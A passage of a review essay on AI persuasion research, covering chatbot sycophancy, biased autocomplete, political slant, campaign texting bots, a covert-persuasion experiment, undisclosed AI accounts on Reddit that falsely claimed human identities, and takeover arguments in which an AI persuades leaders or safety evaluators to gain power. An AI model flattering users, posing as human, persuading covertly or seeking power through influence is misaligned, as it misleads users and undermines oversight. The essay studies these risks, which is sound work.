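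The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, and about 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. It still narrowed the gap between people leaning in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the gap to widen. A second chatbot, told to make people confident in their leaning, narrowed the gap less, and the result did not differ significantly from having no chat.

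Their explanation is that people expect some flattery and discount it. If Ruth knows that an assistant tends to favour her side, one unfavourable study will impress her more than three favourable ones. Consistent with this, the gap narrowed more when the chatbot raised a larger share of opposing arguments and stated more facts. It also narrowed more among people who used AI at least once a week, who have had more practice at discounting flattery.

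Rathje and colleagues' results partly agree, since GPT-4o without special instructions did not make attitudes significantly more extreme. Ordinary assistants therefore probably don't polarize people on most questions, although a more sycophantic one might. A personal conflict is a harder case than either experiment. Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot started with a summary of the decision, so it could point out things the user had overlooked. If Daniel tells a chatbot about a quarrel with Ruth, it has only his account and can't correct it with hers.

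### What has reduced sycophancy

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. One common form was agreeing that another person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side. The rate was 18% when users pushed back against Claude's answer and 9% when they didn't.

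Anthropic then built practice scenarios from the ways people push back, and used them to train Claude Opus 4.7. Researchers tested the new model by having it continue real conversations in which older versions had already been sycophantic. It was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationships, and it also improved on other subjects. However, an older Claude model did the grading, and Anthropic can't say how much of the improvement came from the new scenarios because other parts of the training also changed.

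Training a model to be friendly may make the problem worse. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* reports that, on factual questions where the user stated a wrong belief, models trained to sound warmer made 11 percentage points more errors than the originals. Cheng and colleagues found that a warm tone did not change the effect of a given reply, so the danger seems to come from what a model trained for warmth will agree to.

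Companies also have a commercial reason to keep some sycophancy. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. But there seems to be a limit, because Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic of two chatbots less useful and less enjoyable. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same opening messages to 102 other models and saw no trend towards greater sycophancy over time.

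The operator of a mediation tool can't rely on users to report the fault, because they tend to like it. Somebody has to compare the two interviews instead. Bergen and Kraus cut the number of affirming messages from their mediator by more than half with stricter instructions and a stricter reviewer, so an operator can do a lot without retraining the model.

### Suggestions that appear while people write

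A model can also influence someone by helping them write. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers set up to favour one answer. The assistant changed both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

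*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in March 2026) extended this to more subjects in two experiments with 2,582 people. As participants wrote about questions such as the death penalty or fracking, an assistant offered biased ways to finish their sentences. Their attitudes moved towards the assistant's position, and most did not notice the bias. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports a shift of about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, even for people who did not accept the suggestions. That would be about 12 points on a 100-point scale, close to what Hackenburg and colleagues' AI persuaders achieved by arguing openly, although the experiments are too different to compare directly.

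Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that the researchers told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others afterwards, and that neither approach reduced the shift in their opinions.

Warnings do work in some conversations. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which a chatbot tried to correct people's misconceptions about policy. Telling people that the chatbot was politically biased made it less persuasive, and those who got the stronger warning also rated it as less persuasive, by 0.31 standard deviations. Warnings probably work better here than with writing suggestions because people arguing with a chatbot can identify its claims and discount them, while a suggestion in the middle of their own sentence hardly seems like a claim. But the warning also kept some misconceptions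 from being corrected and slightly lowered people's trust in chatbots generally.

The safest remedy for a mediator is to have Ruth and Daniel each write their opinion before the model suggests any wording. Otherwise a suggested ending could give Daniel a reason he didn't already have, just as a leading question can. The mediator can help him tidy his text later, when he has an original to compare it with.

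### Political slant in ordinary answers

People who ask a chatbot a political question usually want information and may not expect the answer to lean either way. How far answers lean in a study depends on how the researchers ask. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a test before that year's Swedish election, in which six models wrote roughly 148,000 texts on 107 issues. Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT and Mistral were usually near the middle of Swedish politics, and GPT wrote mostly neutral texts. Grok differed significantly from the others on migration, crime and gender.

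The results look very different when a model has to take sides. The research studio Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races in the 2026 US midterm elections, telling them to name one candidate without hedging. Grok 4.7 named the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). OpenAI objected that the test used its developer interface and did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

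Some evidence supports that objection. For *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), Princeton's Algorithms+Elections Project had 160 people ask their own ChatGPT accounts election questions in the last days before the midterms. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about voting. But its answers leaned 0.10 standard deviations further towards the user's party when its memory of earlier conversations was on than when it was off. The lean came mostly from what the answers emphasised, since the sources and tone hardly changed.

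That is a very small difference, roughly a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale, and the project calls its analysis preliminary. It still matters for mediation because it pulls Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions. The simple remedy in this case is to give the mediator no access to either person's earlier chats.

Developers also try to reduce slant directly. Anthropic trains Claude to treat opposing views with equal depth. Claude's system prompt also instructs it to avoid unsolicited political opinions and use neutral terms, according to Fortune (2025). To check the result, Anthropic introduced an automated score for even-handedness in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). A model loses marks if, for example, it writes a long defence of one position and a single sentence for the opposing one.

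Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) lists the scores from November 2025:

| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

Newer models have replaced most of these, and the scores depend partly on the grader. When GPT-5 graded a sample in place of Claude, the largest disagreement was over Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers even-handed when one of them politely failed to do what the user asked.

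Grok's high score can be consistent with the Swedish and American results because the tests measure different things. They also used different prompts and possibly different versions of the model. A model can write equally good essays for both sides on request and still favour one side when it has to choose. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, which rescored an audit by the *Washington Post* using newer models as graders, found a milder version of this pattern. Claude and Gemini carefully presented both sides, but their answers often showed some preference for centre-left views. ChatGPT leaned slightly left.

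Ruth and Daniel should therefore not ask a language model mediator to break a tie. Even if it has summarised both positions fairly, it may show a consistent preference when told to pick one. They would do better to ask a colleague whose leanings they know, or to toss a coin.

### Letting the model decide

Sometimes the influence begins with a user who wants the model to tell them what is true or what to do. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic, used automated tools to look for this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude. The tools rated whether a conversation could lead someone to form false beliefs about reality, hand over a moral judgement, or hand over a decision that depended on their values.

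Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, though the sample could still contain well over a thousand such conversations. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle or health and wellness. In some conversations, Claude confirmed elaborate stories of persecution. In others, it called a partner or relative "toxic" or "narcissistic" based only on the user's account, or wrote complete romantic messages that the user apparently sent unchanged.

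These ratings describe a risk, because the researchers usually couldn't see what people did next. In the few conversations where they could, some users had acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had validated, and others regretted sending messages it had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me".

Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The proportion of rated conversations with such a risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why. Claude may have changed, or the kinds of people who leave ratings, or how much they trust AI.

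The approval ratings make the problem harder to fix, because developers use ratings like these in training. The researchers also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to give higher scores to helpful, honest and harmless replies, and it sometimes scored the riskier reply higher. They did not test a remedy. The closest thing to one is the training that coincided with less sycophancy in Opus 4.7. That training covered some of the same behaviour, such as judging a person who isn't there.

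In a mediation, the warning sign is a change in the questions people ask. Daniel might begin with "How could I explain my worry about cynicism?" and later ask "Is Ruth manipulating me?" or "What should I say to her?" The mediator has no good basis for judging whether Ruth is manipulating him and should tell him so. If he asks what to say, it can ask what he wants her to understand and let him write the message himself.

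The mediator should also avoid replacing the conversation with Ruth. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 592 people discussed a personal problem with a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot, then imagined discussing it with someone close to them. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through, and expected that making the other person understand would take more effort. The effects were small, and the other person was a confidant rather than an opponent. Still, Daniel may see less reason to sit down with Ruth if a private interview leaves him feeling fully understood. The mediator could end each interview by asking what he still needs to find out from her.

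## What happens outside experiments

Hackenburg and colleagues tested AI systems that out-argued expert humans, but the researchers paid people to have these conversations. Outside an experiment, a persuader first has to reach people and get them to talk. The conversation then has to shift their views, and the effect has to last until they vote or act, even as other people argue the opposite.

Suppose a campaign uses a chatbot to try to win over a million voters. All the rates in this table are invented:

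| Step | Invented rate | Voters left |
|---|---|---|
| The campaign's target | | 1,000,000 |
| See its message | 60% | 600,000 |
| Talk to the chatbot | 2% | 12,000 |
| Change their minds | 10% | 1,200 |
| Still agree on election day, after hearing the other side | 15% | 180 |

The campaign gains 180 votes, or about one for every 5,600 voters it targeted. A chatbot that was twice as persuasive would double the total to 360. So would getting 4% of people to talk to it instead of 2%, and that rate has far more room to grow. If half of the people who saw the message talked to the chatbot, the campaign would gain 4,500 votes, even if the chatbot's arguments were no better.

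### The price of a conversation

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) tries to quantify these steps. In one experiment, a chatbot argued that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower college fees that states charge residents. Support rose by about 13 percentage points at first and was still about 5 points higher a month later. A three-minute video of a teacher making the same case did equally well.

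The researchers then bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to a chatbot. They spent about $200 and got 55 conversations, at $3.68 each including the cost of running the model. If one conversation in 20 wins a lasting supporter, that is $74 per persuaded voter. Offering people a dollar to take part brought the cost down to $53, and recruiting them through a survey website brought it down to $48. The estimate for YouTube video ads was $100.

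The chatbot looks cheaper mainly because of one assumption about the ads. The researchers asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of an ad's effect in a survey would remain in real life. The median answer was 14%, but the calculation uses 1%, the lowest answer anyone gave. With the median answer, YouTube ads would win a voter for about $7. The calculation didn't reduce the chatbot's effect in the same way, although people from the survey website seemed more persuadable or more willing to engage than those who came through Meta. So the estimate doesn't show that chatbots are the cheaper way to win votes.

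Few people wanted to talk to the chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the offer of a dollar, 73 (fewer than one in a hundred) wrote at least two messages. *Science* cited this result in its August 2026 feature on AI persuasion, according to Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the feature. Chen and colleagues calculate that the same offer to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes.

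Models have improved since then. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign ads, which earlier models had only matched. But this helps a campaign only if people talk to its chatbot, and greater persuasiveness doesn't give them a reason to start.

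### Texting voters before the midterms

Several campaigns tried to start such conversations by text message before the US midterm elections in November 2026. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes chatbots that record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds. The reported reply rates are low:

- In Wisconsin, a group supporting a liberal candidate for the state's Supreme Court texted more than 1.1 million undecided voters that spring. Just over 10,000 replied, or about 0.9%, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026).
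- Vector Political, a firm that sells AI texting, had sent 2.5 million messages and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred messages, according to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*
- One midterm campaign got replies from 1.7% of the voters it targeted, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, according to Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, who cites CBS News.

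A partner at Vector Political also told NPR that 5% to 10% of people respond. That could fit the firm's totals if it texts the same people several times, or if many replies are too short to count as conversations.

In the campaign that Tadepalli describes, only two or three in every thousand targeted voters had a long exchange. The low rate probably has more to do with campaign texts than with AI. A Republican strategist told NPR that a person almost always writes and sends the first message and that the AI takes over only when somebody answers, so voters who ignore the first text are usually ignoring a message from a person. One woman in Ohio said that getting up to five political texts a day made her "super, super annoyed", and the head of a Democratic technology group called texting a channel that people already hate.

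None of these reports shows whether the conversations changed any votes. The liberal candidate in Wisconsin won easily, but the chatbot would have gained her only about 500 votes if it had persuaded one in 20 of the people who replied. A campaign could measure the effect by leaving a random sample of voters off its texting list and surveying both groups afterwards.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

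A company whose chatbot already has millions of users can reach them without texting anyone. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects, and people quickly noticed. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether a more subtle effort would work.

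They built a chatbot service with web search, a phone app and a daily news digest, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants used it for four weeks to get used to it. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for the next eight weeks and paid them to have at least ten conversations a week:

- The covert group's chatbot had instructions to argue against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everybody, whenever the subject would fit naturally.
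- A control group used the same chatbot without those instructions.
- The third group also used the ordinary chatbot, but at the end had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view of basic income.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a 100-point scale, those shifts would be roughly 1 point and 12 points. The researchers also treated answers to one question, about paying everyone $1,500 a month, as votes, and estimated that the covert chatbot changed the result by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

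One reason for the difference is that basic income rarely came up. The researchers had chosen it partly because it relates to jobs, money and the effects of AI, which people often discuss with chatbots, but the chatbot mentioned it in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. After five weeks, two-thirds of the group had not seen it mentioned. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, but 40% of the covert group still never saw a mention.

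The mentions also had little effect when they happened, so their rarity doesn't explain everything. Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations for people who received the argument at least once because they were in the covert group. People whose earlier chats offered the most openings received the argument more than twice as often as those whose chats offered the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. A remark about basic income is easy to miss in the middle of budgeting advice, and the covert chatbot typically wrote 54 words about basic income in a conversation where it came up, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

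The comparison slightly favors the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect as soon as it ended, while some people in the covert group had last read about basic income weeks earlier. Among people whose chats had given the covert chatbot an opening to bring up the subject in the last 24 hours, the effect was about 0.10 standard deviations. This group wasn't randomly selected, so the figure is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the covert effect fading over time explains some, but not most, of the gap.

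Participants in the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But neither their use of it nor their trust in it fell. The researchers were paying them to use it, so we can't tell how many would have stopped without payment.

### What the covert experiment leaves open

The result is strong evidence against the fear that a company could win people over on an issue by adding an instruction that nobody notices. It is weaker evidence about whether a chatbot could do so by slanting its answers when people ask about the issue themselves.

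A smaller test in the same study suggests that such slanting works better when people discuss the topic directly. Before the main experiment, the researchers paid participants to have one discussion about social media with the chatbot. Some got a version instructed to be positive about social media, and others got one that gave both sides. The positive version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations more, and 0.10 of that remained three weeks later. That is five times the effect of eight weeks of passing remarks about basic income.

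People don't often ask chatbots about politics. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude from late September 2026. About 0.5% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation. But 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues. At that rate, someone who had ten conversations a week would raise such a subject about once every two weeks. In practice, a few very interested people probably account for much of the total, and Velez and colleagues expect them to be the hardest to persuade.

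A chatbot that leaned the same way on every political subject would therefore have more chances to influence users than one that promoted a single policy, but outsiders would also have more answers in which to spot the bias. The experiment didn't test such a chatbot, or a model that the company had trained, rather than only instructed, to persuade.

The small effect is also uncertain. The estimate of 1 percentage point on the $1,500 payment is compatible with effects ranging from 1.6 points in the wrong direction to 3.7 points in the intended one. Few Americans have firm views on basic income, which was expected to make them easier to persuade, so the effect on a choice between two well-known candidates would probably be smaller. But an instruction costs a company almost nothing and applies to all its users at once, so even a fraction of a point could matter in a very close election.

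### Undisclosed bots on Reddit

Most of these obstacles are absent on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum for people who want their opinions challenged, because its posters have already decided to listen. Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers secretly used AI accounts to reply to them.

According to the researchers' summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), language models wrote 16 possible replies to each post, another model picked the best through a knockout tournament, and an account posted the winner after a delay of about 15 minutes. Some replies responded only to the post. Others also used the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had guessed from the person's last 100 posts and comments. A third kind came from a model the researchers had trained on comments that had previously changed people's views.

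The replies that used personal details earned a delta, the forum's mark for a changed view, 18% of the time. The rate was 17% for replies based only on the post, 9% for replies from the specially trained model, and about 3% for human comments. The small gap between the first two rates fits the finding from larger experiments that personal details add little.

An average human comment is a low standard, because many people write only a quick line, so the researchers also compared their accounts with individual users who had posted at least 30 comments in a year. The personalised replies did better than 99% of these users. But a delta can mean a small concession as well as a complete change of mind. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because they dropped every post that was later deleted. If people who had not been persuaded were more likely to delete their posts,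 the true rate would be lower.

The accounts also made false claims about who they were. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) studied 1,532 of the comments, which the forum's moderators released with Reddit's permission. In 43% of them, the account claimed an identity, such as a profession, a nationality or a history of trauma. In 65%, it appealed to personal experience, which a language model doesn't have. The Zurich team had a researcher review every comment for harmful or unethical content, and the review evidently let these claims through.

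We can't tell how much the lies helped. In one of the experiments by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot that called itself human was no more persuasive than one that said it was an AI. But a made-up story about being a trauma counsellor is a much stronger claim, and readers may treat it as evidence. The 18% comes from an AI that argued well and invented a past, so an honest chatbot might do worse.

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the forum in April. The main objections were that nobody had agreed to take part, that the researchers had profiled people without their permission, and that people looking for a sincere argument had received false testimony. Reddit's chief legal officer called the study "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced legal action, as Live Science reported. The university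 stood by its approval of the study but gave the lead researcher a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The university later said that the team would not publish the results and that its ethics committee would review such studies more strictly.

The study is one of the few tests of AI persuasion on people who didn't know they were in an experiment, but only a short summary of its results exists. Much of its realism came from the deception, so nobody can ethically repeat it in the same form. A forum could agree to a version in which members opt in, knowing that some replies will come from AI but not which ones. Members might then read every reply more warily.

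### Is AI persuasion missing from the world?

In an essay published two weeks after the midterms, Tadepalli argues that superhuman persuasion should have had visible effects by now. Every campaign and intelligence agency can use these models. If they were as persuasive outside experiments as in them, somebody would be winning elections with them, and Tadepalli finds no sign of that.

Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads. Republicans did about 90% of that spending and lost badly. Tadepalli reasons that effective AI messages would have produced a late swing towards Republicans that the polls partly missed, but the polls had underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

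This is weak evidence about the effects of conversations with AI. An AI-generated ad can't answer a viewer's objections, and the experiments found large effects mainly when people could reply. An election result also has too many causes to isolate the effect of the ads. Republicans might have lost by more without them, and if the ads changed minds before the last polls, those polls would already include the effect. The polls could also have been wrong because of who answered them or who turned out to vote.

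The low reply rates to campaign texts are better evidence, but they suggest only that a chatbot would reach few voters. If about 1% of voters reply and the chatbot persuades one in 20 of those, it moves one voter in 2,000. Nobody could detect that in an election result, even if every conversation worked as well as in the laboratory. We therefore can't tell from the lack of a visible swing whether the conversations failed to persuade people or hardly took place.

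Tadepalli also points to covert influence operations, in which governments or companies spread messages through fake accounts. OpenAI has published reports since 2024 on Russian, Chinese and Iranian operations that used ChatGPT. In the first report, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts. Many used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

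These operations had trouble finding an audience, as the texting campaigns did. But the report dates from a time when models were much less capable, and it covers only operations that OpenAI detected, which could leave out more skilful ones. Tadepalli adds that bots on social media are easy to see and don't appear to persuade anyone, and mentions hundreds of fake accounts that argued for letting the chip maker Nvidia sell to China. The Zurich experiment weakens this point, because it suggests that some bots pass as human and so go unnoticed. According to the researchers, no ChangeMyView user ever suggested that AI had written the comments posted by the experiment's accounts.

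Tadepalli explains the lack of persuasion outside experiments by arguing that campaigns can't count on the attention people give in experiments. This explanation is more convincing than the claim that persuasion is lacking. Simon also sees attention as the main obstacle and points out that it limits beneficial uses too, so a chatbot that could talk people out of a conspiracy theory still has to get them to use it.

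Both arguments apply best to persuaders who have to find an audience, but some voters now start the conversation themselves. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a voter who asked Claude how to stop a Republican candidate in the Los Angeles mayoral primary. Claude linked to voter guides, described each race, and advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over another candidate, Nithya Raman. Nobody had to buy an ad or text her to reach her, and she asked because she was still undecided.

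## The argument over large-scale danger

Few voters reply to campaign chatbots, which limits the chatbots' effect on elections. But some researchers worry that AI could persuade a few powerful people, such as heads of government, and that future systems could be much more persuasive than today's. They think persuasion could help an AI system, or a small group that controls one, take power.

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Persuasion Tools*, made an early version of this argument, when GPT-3 had just made good chatbots seem possible. The essay considered better versions of existing tools, such as feeds that choose what people read and software that coaches someone on what to say next. Kokotajlo argued that ideological movements would use these tools to win converts and keep members loyal. Movements with more money and data would build better tools, so the world would probably end up with fewer and stronger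 ideologies, and people would find it harder to recognise and solve shared problems. None of this requires an AI with goals of its own. Kokotajlo expected gradual progress and improving defences, and gave only a 5% chance that the problem would prove more important than AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend).

Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, gives the case its present form. Linch writes for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI. The main premises are:

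1. AI persuasion is already well within the human range.
2. It can go far beyond the best humans, and is reasonably likely to do so soon.
3. Superhuman persuasion would be a key ability in many of the earliest and likeliest routes to an AI takeover.
4. Even without a takeover it could be catastrophic, by spreading false beliefs or by entrenching preferences that people would not have reached after better reflection.

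Linch uses "persuasion" for almost any skilled social influence, including deception, and excludes only crude threats and bribes. The term also covers changing what people expect one another to do. For example, an AI that convinced each of several generals that the others supported a coup might lead them all to support it.

### How persuasive models are, and could become

Linch compares models' persuasiveness with that of the median person, the median professional at their own work, and the very best humans, such as Bill Clinton talking politics in person. Linch puts mid-2026 models between the median professional and the very best humans in short text conversations, but between the median person and the median professional in the wider world, where persuasion includes building relationships and movements.

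The lower estimate rests mainly on how little has visibly changed. Industries that depend on persuasion seem to have adopted language models at about the usual rate for office work, while software engineers, whose tasks the models do very well, adopted them much faster. This evidence is indirect, since a sales firm may hold back for legal or reputational reasons.

Linch's *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings but (probably) not in the world* (2026) also gives a reason to think experiments understate what models can do. Contractors for OpenAI rated GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile of human replies on ChangeMyView, but the University of Zurich's undisclosed AI accounts reached the 98th percentile on the forum itself. The two figures measure different things, and the Zurich accounts used false identities. Linch thinks the deception makes the test more realistic,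 because anyone using AI to seize power would probably lie too.

In this argument, superhuman persuasion means being substantially better than Clinton at politics, or than the Chinese premier Zhou Enlai at diplomacy, not hypnosis. A model could learn this from millions of conversations, since a developer can find out within minutes whether a conversation changed somebody's mind. A developer could also train a model to persuade by accident, because asking people whether an answer convinced them is much cheaper than paying an expert to check it. In the 2025 study of 19 models, though, deliberate training made models only modestly more persuasive.

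*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that a small advantage over humans could be enough to gain power, but it also mentions another reason for doubt. Persuasion has long helped humans reproduce, so evolution may already have made us good at it and left less room for improvement. This seems truer of charm than of speed or knowledge. The AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments beat elite debaters by supplying more information faster, and no human can do that with a million people at once.

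It also matters whether superhuman persuasion arrives before or after other AI abilities. In a 2023 post that Tadepalli quotes, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general ...". Linch has recently become less confident that superhuman persuasion will arrive before AI can do all AI research on its own, and now leans towards treating a pause in AI development as the higher priority. If automated research comes first, superhuman persuasion might arrive along with many other dangerous abilities.

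### Taking power through other people

Until robots can do most physical work, an AI that wanted power would need people to act for it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that such an AI might not need to persuade many people. In a strict hierarchy, it would need to influence only the leader, because everyone else follows orders. It could offer a dictator new technology or a political advantage in return for help with its own goals, such as more data centres or weaker regulation of AI. Hackenburg and colleagues mention a more immediate target, the people who check whether AI systems are safe.

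A commenter on *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive*, a LessWrong post, asks what catastrophic action an AI could persuade people to take that human advisers could not. Rulers have always had flatterers and schemers around them. One answer is that human advisers want different things and compete with one another, while copies of a single model could advise many leaders at once and all favor the same outcomes. The commenter worries more about whether we can build trustworthy AI advisers for times when events move too fast for people to follow. Leaders might then follow bad advice without any persuasion.

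*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that a concentration of power is not by itself a catastrophe, and that anyone who predicts one should explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available ways of correcting it fail. That is reasonable, and the answer will depend on whom the AI influences. A dictator who took an AI's bad advice might face few checks, but a prime minister who took it would still have to face a cabinet, a parliament and the press.

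### Persuasion by good deals

Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, argues that an AI could become extremely influential without the trickery that most accounts of dangerous persuasion involve. The easiest way to persuade someone to do something is to find an action that really is in their interest and show them the evidence. An AI could be superhumanly good at finding actions that benefit both the other person and itself. Honest persuasion therefore sets a lower bound on how persuasive an AI could be, and Binder expects that bound to be well above human level for a sufficiently intelligent model.

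Two parties can make only so many useful deals with each other, so the most powerful persuaders arrange deals among other people. Binder's example is Lyndon Johnson, who became the Democratic leader in the US Senate when the post carried much blame and little formal power. Senators often sat on committees that didn't suit them. Johnson treated all 203 committee seats as possible trades and persuaded senators to swap, which left them better off and in his debt. He did the same with votes, campaign money and local projects. Many senators disliked and distrusted him but still took the deals.

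The AI mediator that found a bargain for Ruth and Daniel would be doing the same thing on a tiny scale. An AI that found bargains for millions of people would learn more with each deal and could use the money and favours it earned to arrange bigger ones.

The danger is that deals with an AI can benefit each person who accepts one but leave everyone worse off if they all accept. Suppose an AI offers each of 1,000 companies a deal worth £50,000, and every deal makes the AI slightly more powerful, which costs all 1,000 companies £100 each. A company that accepts is £49,900 better off than if it had refused, whatever the others do. But if all of them accept, each gains £50,000 from its own deal and loses £100,000 from the combined effect of all the deals.

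Binder thinks that competition between AIs could limit how much any one of them gains, and that people might have a "guardian-angel" AI to compare offers for them. But an AI that started slightly ahead could find better trades and use the proceeds to extend its lead until it dominated.

This argument avoids the main obstacle to political chatbots, because people would come to the AI for help. But it assumes that many valuable trades remain undiscovered. Markets, brokers and politicians have presumably found the easy ones already, and the persuasion experiments provide no evidence of how many are left.

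### Who gains from cheap persuasion

Hackenburg and colleagues are mainly concerned with who uses persuasive AI. Large companies, political campaigns and governments already spend heavily on influencing the public and can most easily obtain and run the best systems. Because the AI beat experts as well as amateurs, these organizations could use it to replace their professional persuaders in text conversations.

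Equal access wouldn't remove the problem, because the companies that build the models can decide which positions the models will argue for. If every campaign rents the same chatbot, and it argues much better for a tax cut than for a tax rise, the company that built it has influenced the result without openly taking a side.

Cheap persuasion could also help groups with less money. A small charity that can't afford canvassers may be able to afford a chatbot, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that this could help it compete with richer rivals.

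### False beliefs and unexamined values

Linch's fourth premise could hold even if no one seized power. If AI persuasion left many people with false beliefs about AI, they would make worse decisions about it. Values could be harder to correct than beliefs, because evidence seldom proves a value wrong and people rarely want to lose the values they hold.

Some evidence suggests that chatbots can change moral views. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), short discussions made people judge norm violations either more leniently or more harshly, and the effects were, if anything, stronger two weeks later. But two weeks is a short time, and the changes in policy views that Hackenburg and colleagues measured had mostly disappeared after five to ten months.

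A chatbot could entrench a person's political views without changing them. Someone who talks to a chatbot every evening to strengthen a political loyalty may stop being moved by good objections to it. Experiments that measure attitude shift would miss this effect. To detect it, researchers would have to present the same objection to people who had and hadn't used a chatbot this way, and compare their responses.

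### Why sceptics expect less

Transformer's *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy* gives several reasons to expect AI persuasion to have a limited effect on elections. Political views are hard to change, people are sceptical of political messages, and every message competes for scarce attention. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks misinformation is barely a problem, according to 80,000 Hours, which interviewed him. The evolutionary argument for such views is that people who were easily talked into harming themselves would have done badly, so we should have inherited some wariness.

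Another argument is that rival persuaders cancel out. If two opposing campaigns each have a chatbot that moves people 5 points toward its side, and both reach everybody, the net effect is zero. If one reaches 60% of voters and the other 40%, average opinion moves by 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = 1 point toward the first. Cancelling out therefore depends on both sides having similar reach as well as similar models. It also depends on there being an opposing side, and a lonely pensioner who is being scammed usually has no chatbot arguing against the scammer.

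*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) uses game theory to work out when competing AI systems could serve a person well even though none fully shares that person's interests. Its central assumption is that the systems' biases roughly cancel out under suitable non-negative weights. If one system's bias towards a product is +2 and another's is −1, counting the second system twice brings the total to zero. If both biases are positive, no positive weights can cancel them. AI companies compete for customers, but they may all want weak regulation, so competition between their models offers little protection on that subject.

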